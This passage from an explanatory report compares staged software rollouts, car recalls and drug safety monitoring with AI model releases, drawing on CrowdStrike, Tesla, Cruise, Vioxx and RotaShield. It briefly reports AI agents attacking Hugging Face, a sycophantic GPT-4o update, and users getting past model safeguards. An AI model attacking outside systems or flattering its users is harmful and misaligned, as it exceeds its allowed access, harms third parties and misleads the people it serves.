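Microsoft was releasing the update gradually, but GamesBeat's *Microsoft halts Windows 10 October 2018 Update* noted that anyone could download it manually. The company paused the rollout within a week. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) says the company withdrew every version, including the one for servers. This protected everyone who had not installed the update, but people who had lost files needed a backup or recovery software. Recovery software works only until the computer writes over the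 deleted data.

Microsoft gave the corrected version to its testers first and resumed the general release on 13 November. It also began letting testers mark how serious a problem was, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft fixes Windows 10 October 2018 Update data deletion issues*. This was a sensible fix, because Microsoft had received the warnings and had only failed to pick them out. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o in 2025, when it launched the model even though some testers felt something was off.

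### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. The company updates the program itself occasionally, and much more often sends out small files, called content, that define what the program detects.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content file that crashed Windows (CrowdStrike, 2024). Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

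CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch: the template for the new content had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. The July file required a specific value there, and the program read past the end of its list into memory outside it. CrowdStrike used software to check content before release, but that software was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

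CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but it sent content updates to everyone at once. The company described this content as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver" (The Hacker News, 2024). That is true, but data can crash a program too.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which is fast. If it had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Security companies have a reason to hurry, because their customers stay exposed to a new attack until the content arrives. But this file was for gathering information about possible new techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done customers little harm.

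Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each one. It took ten days to bring about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

Afterwards CrowdStrike (2024) promised to release content in stages, starting with a canary deployment, and to monitor each stage more closely. It also promised to test with deliberately damaged files, test rollback, and handle errors better so that a bad file would no longer crash the machine. By August it had added new deployment stages, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The company also commissioned an outside review and agreed to work with Microsoft on moving security functions out of the kernel.

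The dispute over who pays shows how much a contract may limit a software company's liability. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let much of Delta's lawsuit go ahead, including a gross negligence claim.

AI developers have equivalents of CrowdStrike's content, such as a chatbot's standing instructions and filter settings. A developer that releases new models in stages but changes those instructions for everyone at once takes the same risk as CrowdStrike. xAI did something close to this in May 2025, when one edit in the middle of the night changed Grok's answers across X.

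### How a download can be a recall

A car with over-the-air updates downloads new software through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection and installs it while parked. In the United States, such an update can still be a recall. Carmakers certify their own cars, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. These duties apply whether the repair is a software update or a new part. If a carmaker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

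A recall can begin after the repair is finished. The robotaxi company Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) when all the affected cars already had the new software. The cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. The filing put the defect and the remedy on public record, so that NHTSA could later check whether the remedy had worked.

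Over-the-air updates reach far more cars than garage repairs do, because owners often ignore recall letters. Tesla's update to fix a fault in detecting an unlatched bonnet had reached 1,836,632 of 1,849,638 cars (99.3%) by July 2026, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

Software fixes have also satisfied the regulator in several cases. NHTSA ended an inquiry into Tesla's remote driving feature after the company improved how the cars detected obstacles, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported. None of the incidents in that inquiry was a major crash. In June 2026 the agency closed an inquiry into power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas, which the company had recalled and fixed remotely, according to Quartz (2026).

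### Tesla's driver-assistance recalls

Tesla sells two systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. Autopilot is for simpler driving, mostly on highways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets. Tesla called FSD a beta for years while customers used it on public roads.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled the 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were due to get it. According to the recall report (23V-085), NHTSA was concerned that the system might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, enter a junction on a yellow light without due care or react too slowly to a new speed limit. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out new software. It knew of no deaths or injuries from these faults.

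The much larger December 2023 recall covered 2,031,220 cars, every Tesla with any version of Autopilot, and addressed the driver's behaviour as well as the software's. NHTSA had examined 956 crashes, and its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 467 of them into three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

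The remedy had five parts:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. If they then overrode the steering by accident, the cruise control would switch off too, and the car would slow down noticeably.
- Autopilot demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- It watched drivers more closely just after they had switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
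- Warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

NHTSA closed its original inquiry in April 2024 and immediately opened a "recall query" to investigate whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla that May, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental override of the steering. The agency also tested the old and new software at its own test centre with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when warnings began.

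The one-pull setting was also off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had shown that the changes would improve safety.

The 20 crashes alone do not prove that the remedy failed. It would look like a success if cars without it had 40 crashes over the same distance on Autopilot, but a failure if they had 10. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy. It also asked why Tesla had since changed one part of the remedy, and why two further safety updates were not part of the recall. These questions are worth asking about any remote fix, because a later update can weaken it unnoticed.

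The recall query still seems to be open more than two and a half years after it began. NHTSA also has several inquiries into FSD.

| Inquiry | Began | Cars covered | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot remedy works | April 2024 | 2.0 million | NHTSA asked for data in May 2024 |
| FSD in glare, fog and dust | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | An engineering analysis from March 2026, with new questions to Tesla in July |
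| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.9 million | 58 incidents under review by March 2026 |

The visibility inquiry is the clearest example of a fix whose value nobody outside the company can judge. By March 2026 NHTSA had found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed to detect poor camera visibility or warned the driver too late. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency did not know which cars had the update or when they had received it. It also thought that gaps in Tesla's data might have led the company to under-report crashes.

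NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether a newer way of processing camera images would have helped. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone.

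NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations covers running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes, so the agency is again examining how FSD behaves at junctions, as it did before the February 2023 recall. The earlier fix may have been incomplete, but Tesla has changed the software so much since then that the faults may be new. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths, based on federal filings. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and redactions in the filings make it hard for the public to tell whether it did.

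Waymo's fix for school buses also did not end the problem. The company finished updating its cars in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA opened a recall query on 9 November 2026. Waymo has been more cautious with some other faults. NHTSA recorded that the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for cars that drove into closed construction zones.

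### Cruise, October 2023

California can act much faster against robotaxis because a company needs a state permit to run them. The company needs separate permits to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public, so the state must approve each stage of the rollout.

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

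California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging, which Cruise denied. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, sometimes over a faulty connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

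Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days and in November recalled the software in 950 cars. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

California stopped Cruise after one injury, but FSD is still in use after dozens of crashes. Legally, a Tesla's driver is responsible for the car, and Tesla can sell it without the kind of permit that Cruise needed to operate. Stopping Cruise also disrupted fewer people, because it had only a few hundred cars in service and its passengers could take another taxi, whereas millions of people have bought a Tesla. Even so, California needed an honest account of the accident to act quickly, and it took three weeks to decide that it had not received one.

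### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Ordinary software | Cars | Hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | Mostly users, and people who rely on them | Drivers, passengers and others on the road | Users, and anyone whom a user or the model affects |
| Can engineers reproduce a fault? | Usually | Often, from the car's data | Sometimes, and only as a rate |
| Can a regulator compel a fix? | Rarely | Yes | In the EU, yes. In the US, through no settled process |
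| Does anyone outside check the fix? | Customers | NHTSA, slowly | Sometimes outside testers |

Beta testers of ordinary software can protect themselves by backing up their files first. A pedestrian near a car running FSD can't take a similar precaution, and neither can the target of a scam written with a chatbot. A faulty car can hurt only people near it, but AI models can do harm from a distance, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers.

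Engineers could load CrowdStrike's faulty file onto a test machine, watch it crash, correct the file and watch the machine run. Some AI faults can be checked the same way, including the server faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. But if a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, the rule of three means that its developer would need about 3,000 answers after a patch, with no dangerous ones among them, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Adams could also treat each fault as a separate mistake that a programmer could remove, whereas nobody can repair a model's weights one mistake at a time.

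The United States has no AI regulator with powers to compel companies like NHTSA's. The government did force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it gave no details of its concern in its letter. When NHTSA writes to Tesla, it identifies the crashes and asks numbered questions. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

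NHTSA's methods are hard to apply to AI models because models are replaced much faster than cars. A car stays on the road for well over a decade, so an inquiry that takes two years still protects most of its owners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months, so an inquiry that long would probably end after customers had moved on to another model. Recalls also require the maker to reach every car, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot reach every copy that people have downloaded.

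AI developers could test their fixes better than carmakers do. If the old fault is mild enough to leave in place, a provider can keep a small control group on the old version and measure what the fix changed. For Tesla, the same test would mean leaving some drivers with a potentially fatal defect. Outsiders, however, can test fixes to cars more easily than fixes to AI models. NHTSA can compare a Tesla running the old software with one running the new, but once a provider replaces a hosted model, nobody outside the company can use the old version.

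A patch against misuse also differs from a patch for a steering fault because some people will try to defeat it. The closest example in cars is the Autopilot recall. Tesla was trying to stop drivers from using its product in a way it forbids, and some had bought weights to hang on the steering wheel so that the car would register them as holding it. A driver who fools one car endangers the people around it, but someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can publish the method for every other user to try the same day.

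## Drug approval and safety monitoring after sale

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars. Monitoring for side effects after a drug goes on sale, known as pharmacovigilance, is in addition to the tests the company must complete beforehand.

Congress imposed those tests after two disasters, as Graham (2004) recounts in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. A liquid medicine made with a chemical used in antifreeze killed about 100 people, and in 1938 Congress began requiring evidence of safety before approval. Between 1957 and 1961, the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children outside the United States. A 1962 law tightened the safety requirements and made companies show that their drugs work.

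### From the first trial to general sale

A new drug normally goes through six steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals.
2. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take it so that researchers can find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
4. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients get either the drug or an alternative, usually at random. The FDA has generally expected at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.
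5. The FDA approves the drug for a stated disease and dose, with a label that lists the known risks.
6. The company and the FDA watch for new side effects.

Drug trials look a lot like a staged rollout, since more people get the drug at each step. But a regulator decides whether the drug goes on general sale, and the company has to supply the evidence.

Drug trials include far fewer people than may later take the drug. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to estimate how common a reaction could be even if nobody in the trials had it.

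| Kind of medicine | Median number of people who took it | How common an unseen reaction could still be |
|---|---|---|
| For rare diseases | 333 | 1 in 110 |
| For other diseases | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |

Slow reactions are even easier to miss. Under an international guideline from 1994, drugs that people take for years should be tested on at least 1,000 people, but only 100 of them need to have taken the drug for a year. A reaction that takes a year to appear could affect 1 in 33 people and still not occur in any of those 100. Bouwman and colleagues note that the guideline gave no reasons for its numbers, and found that the median number of people tested fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017.

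Trials can also miss an increase in a common health problem. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 15. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone often produces a difference of five heart attacks.

Regulators expect to learn more about a drug after they approve it. Downing and colleagues (2017; abstract reproduced in katheride, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Of the 123 events, 61 were new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label), 59 were safety announcements, and three were withdrawals. The FDA had usually been right to allow the drug but had known too little about its risks.

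### Finding a signal in reports

Doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected side effects to national databases. A report doesn't show that the drug caused the problem, and the databases are too large for anyone to judge each report separately. Analysts therefore look for drugs for which one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed a simple way to do this in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. The numbers in this example are invented.

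| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 600 | *d* = 99,400 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (12/400) / (600/100,000) = 3% / 0.6% = 5

Liver failure therefore makes up five times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of the other drugs' reports. Evans and colleagues count a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, is at least 4. Here there are 12 reports where about 2.4 would be expected, and chi-squared is about 38, so the signal is strong.

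A signal is only a reason to investigate. Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in the United Kingdom and found 481 signals. 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illness, and the other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further study.

A PRR of 5 also doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out that the databases don't show how many people took the drug, so nobody can calculate the true risk from them. Unrelated reports can also hide a signal. If a news story prompted 400 more people to report a rash from the new drug, the share of its reports that mention liver failure would fall to 12 in 800 and the PRR to 2.5, although the drug would be just as dangerous.

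The biggest weakness is that most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94% (*Why are there deadly drugs?*). The median was still 85% for particular serious reactions to particular drugs (*Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*). If people under-report every reaction equally, the PRR stays the same, but the signal takes longer to appear. As with AI incidents, it takes about 50 cases to produce three reports if 6% are reported.

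### RotaShield, 1998–1999

Voluntary reports worked well for RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. In rare cases the vaccine caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it.

The trials had given a hint of this risk. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines had 5 cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 who got a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the label still mentioned the risk, and officials asked doctors to report any cases.

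By 7 July 1999, the national vaccine database had 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given RotaShield. In the eight years before RotaShield, it had received four such reports about all other vaccines, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. But about 15 infants would have been expected to fall ill in the week after a dose even if the vaccine had no effect. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses. One week after each dose adds up to about 29,000 years of infants' lives, and the normal rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year.

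CDC was worried because doctors report only some cases, and because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early figures from Minnesota and California also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk, though neither result was statistically significant. On 16 July CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine until November. Waiting did little harm to American children, because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

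Larger studies then found that infants were at least 30 times as likely as usual to have the condition three to seven days after the first dose. They estimated the extra risk at 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 11,000. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October, about 13 months after approval. The first 15 infants all recovered, though at least eight needed surgery.

CDC said the system succeeded because the harm was distinctive, came soon after vaccination and was common enough to detect. Testers also applied what they had learned. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) describes a trial of a later rotavirus vaccine with 71,725 infants, about five times as many as in the earlier trials combined. The trial found no significant increase in intussusception.

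### Vioxx, 1999–2004

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999 and stayed on the market for more than five years, although it caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when such a patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a Merck trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA added the risk to Vioxx's label in 2002, but Graham, who worked on drug safety at the agency, testified that this did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its trials, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx than among those on a placebo.

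Graham's study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), found that naproxen did not protect the heart. Patients on high doses of Vioxx had about 3.6 times the risk of these events as patients on Celebrex, a rival drug, though the true figure could have been from 1.3 to 10. Estimates of the total harm also vary widely.

| Estimated extra cases | Basis | Main weakness |
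|---|---|---|
| 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US | Graham's study | Celebrex may carry some of the same risk, which would make the estimate too low |
| 88,000 to 139,000 in the US | The risks in Merck's two trials | Ordinary patients may differ from those in the trials |
| 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide | APPROVe's 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients, multiplied by 80 million users | Most users probably took the drug for less time than the trial's patients |

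Graham gave the first two estimates to the Senate and thought that 30% to 40% of the people counted in the second had probably died. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives the third. Even the lowest estimate shows how much harm a small extra risk can do when millions of people take a drug.

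Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about it afterwards, so acting against the drug would have meant admitting a mistake. He said the agency also wanted 95% certainty that a drug was dangerous before it acted, which he compared with leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. Graham was in a dispute with his managers when he testified, but the order of events supports him, because the FDA had the VIGOR results four years before Vioxx was withdrawn.

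### Searching health records

Health records show who took a drug and who later had a heart attack, even if nobody suspected a connection. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) looked back at records covering 30 million Europeans and found a strong link between Vioxx and heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000. The World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports showed a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after Vioxx had been withdrawn. People then reported old cases, and 93% of the heart attacks in that database had happened while the drug was still on sale.

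Moslemzadeh and colleagues found the link in British records within two years of launch with one method and within three with another. However, both teams already knew which link to look for. If analysts check 1,000 drugs for 100 reactions each, and 5% of harmless pairs look suspicious by chance, they get about 5,000 false alarms. Patadia and colleagues add that getting access to the data might take another 6 to 12 months, and that their method did not correct for other differences between patients.

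The FDA created Sentinel in 2008 to monitor the safety of drugs on the market. It searches insurers' and hospitals' records, and by 2016 it held data on 178 million members of health plans. Because these records also cover people who took a drug and stayed well, analysts can estimate the drug's risk, which they can't do with voluntary reports.

### Accelerated approval

In 1992 the FDA began letting companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before they had finished testing whether the drugs helped patients. A company must first show that the drug affects a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial. This route accounted for 16% of new drug approvals in 2023, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process*.

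Accelerated approval comes closer than any other drug rule to replacing tests before sale with tests afterwards. The case for it is strong because a dying patient may not have time to wait for a full trial, but the later trials have often failed to show a benefit. Advisory Board (2024) summarised a study of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 (43%) helped patients live longer or better and had failed to show this for 19 (41%). The rest were still in trials. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine got it without such evidence.

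Patients also take the failed drugs for years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that, by August 2025, 23 cancer treatments that had received accelerated approval from the FDA based on trials without a control group had lost that approval, after an average of 5.0 years and a maximum of 10.1 years. Downing and colleagues also found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval as among others, after adjusting for other differences.

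Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry its remaining trials. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that a third of drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that a third of those were overdue, BioPharma Dive reported. Four were more than five years late, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. From 2018 to 2021, the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reported separate research that found that more than half of confirmatory trials were late and that companies faced few consequences.

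*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tend to finish soonest, so a late trial is a warning sign about the drug. A company can also resist withdrawing a failing drug. The maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, refused to withdraw it after the FDA concluded that it lacked evidence of effectiveness, according to FDLI's *The Accelerated Approval Program*.

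Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022. According to HCPLive, the law gives the FDA more power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, makes companies report progress every six months, and sets out a clearer procedure for withdrawal. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that most of the new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had such trials at least under way. Many of those trials are still years from producing results, but the reform moved part of the work to before the drug is sold.

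### Drugs and AI models

Governments added pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after sale, to a legal duty to test drugs first, and that duty still applies. People who want to release AI early and monitor it sometimes follow the example of pharmacovigilance, but no American regulator has to approve an AI model before its developer sells it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require approval before release either. Laws on reporting AI incidents therefore require monitoring like that for drugs, but without prior approval.

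A developer that drops a test because it will monitor the model after release relaxes testing more than accelerated approval does. Under accelerated approval, a drug company has to promise a specific trial by a specific date, and the FDA can order the drug off the market. When OpenAI stopped testing new models for persuasion, it set no date for a later test.

AI developers also lack half of the data that made the Vioxx studies possible. Health records showed both the prescription and the heart attack, but chatbot logs don't show what happens to users after the conversation. If a chatbot made depression slightly more common among its users, voluntary reports would probably miss it, because the harm would be much more like Vioxx's than RotaShield's. To measure it, researchers would have to link people's chats to their medical records, which many users would refuse.

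The comparison with drugs is disputable, partly because AI changes much faster. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, while GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about 21 months, less than half the 4.2 years that a typical first safety event took in Downing's study. Safety findings that took that long would often come too late, as would the results of an inquiry at NHTSA's pace. However, AI can also be tested faster. Developers can run a million test conversations in a short time, whereas testing a year of drug treatment takes at least a year. Fast testing doesn't help detect effects that develop slowly in people, such as dependence.

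An AI model also has no single dose or disease to test. The FDA can ask whether 25 milligrams of a painkiller relieves arthritis in adults, but nobody can run a single trial to find out whether a chatbot is safe for everything people ask it. Regulators could still test particular uses, such as advice about medicines, or particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Drugs aren't strictly limited to their approved uses either, since doctors may prescribe them for other diseases.

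The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how delay can also do harm. In 1999 rotavirus killed about 600,000 small children a year worldwide, but only 20 to 40 in the United States. With roughly 130 million births a year, the worldwide toll was about 45 deaths for every 10,000 children born, while the vaccine caused one or two bowel obstructions for every 10,000 infants who received it. American doctors could prevent most deaths by giving sick children fluids, so withdrawing the vaccine made sense there. In a country where many children had no such care, an effective vaccine would probably have been worth the risk. The same reasoning supports the limited previews that gave powerful AI models first to defenders, who had the most to lose by waiting.

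## Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed to it

Before someone joins a drug trial, researchers must explain the known risks and get that person's consent. An AI developer has no such duty to the people who use a newly released model, even when it expects to learn about the model's faults from them. Critics of early release therefore make a charge with three parts:

1. The developer saves money and time by releasing a model before testing it adequately.
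2. Other people bear the cost of finding the remaining faults.
3. Those people have not given informed consent.

A reasonable standard for testing "adequately" is that a developer should run any test that costs less than the harm it would prevent, counting harm to everybody. Suppose a test costs $2 million, including sales lost through the delay, and would prevent $10 million of harm. If the developer would bear only $500,000 of that harm, skipping the test saves it a net $1.5 million and costs other people $9.5 million.

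### What defenders reply

Defenders of early release point out that delay also harms people. If the test also kept $9 million of benefits from users, its full cost would be $11 million, and the developer would be right to skip it. The strength of this argument depends on what users would miss. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people already had a working chatbot, so they would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for tests of sycophancy. Patients could lose much more by waiting for a tool that detects a cancer doctors often miss. Even then, the patients who gain from an early release may not be the people it harms.

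The usual answer to the second part is that no amount of testing removes all risk. A research description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, makes this point about new technologies in general. This is true, so a fault found after release doesn't prove the developer was careless. But it doesn't excuse skipping an affordable test that would have found the fault, and it leaves open who should pay for faults that nobody could have found. A bakery can't guarantee that no loaf will contain a stone, but a customer who breaks a tooth on one still expects the bakery to pay the dental bill.

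One argument that users consent to the risk is that they gain from a new model and can decline to use it. This argument works well for the pilot of Claude in Chrome, because Anthropic published the share of test attacks that had got past its safeguards and subscribers chose whether to take part. But subscribers could not consent for the people whose private messages were in their inboxes.

### What terms of service can cover

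Someone who clicks "I agree" has accepted a contract, but they have given informed consent only if they understood the main risks, were capable of judging them and were free to refuse.

Paying adults come closest to having agreed to the risk. They can read about a chatbot's faults and cancel their subscriptions, so accepting the terms is fair evidence that they accept ordinary errors. It shows little about whether they accept changes the company doesn't announce, like the GPT-4o update. Customers may also disagree with the company about what they accepted. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users allege that people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

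Children can't judge such risks for themselves. OpenAI's terms tell users under 18 to get a parent's permission, but a parent can give informed permission only if someone has explained the danger. Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI after his 15-year-old son died by suicide in April 2026, said, "We felt that our son is totally safe" (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

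People in crisis may be adults who pay every month, but a crisis can impair their judgement when they need it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Someone's acceptance of the terms two years earlier, when they were well, is weak evidence that they would now accept the risk of a safeguard failing.

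Bystanders have accepted no terms at all, and several have gone to court:

- One case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
- A woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported.
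- The insurer Nippon Life alleges that somebody who used ChatGPT in place of a lawyer caused it legal trouble, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*.

If the allegations are true, none of these people or companies could have avoided the harm by declining to use ChatGPT.

### A release as an experiment

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), discussing one of his articles, asked why Steve Jobs could launch the iPhone without the decade of trials that a new cancer drug would have needed.

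In medical research, an independent committee reviews the plan before anyone takes part. Participants learn about the risks and can leave at any time, and children get extra protection. Few AI releases would meet those standards, but applying them in full to every software change would be absurd. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* points out that technologies are experimental to different degrees, and that even a new bridge is partly an experiment. A small change to a chatbot's tone needs fewer precautions than a new ability to act on a user's computer.

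Van de Poel adapted four principles of medical ethics to technology: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. He used them to derive sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment. The table applies the conditions to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and its verdicts are rough judgements.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before launch | No |
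| Someone monitors the effects and respects privacy | OpenAI noticed the fault in about three days, but could not see what happened in users' lives | Partly |
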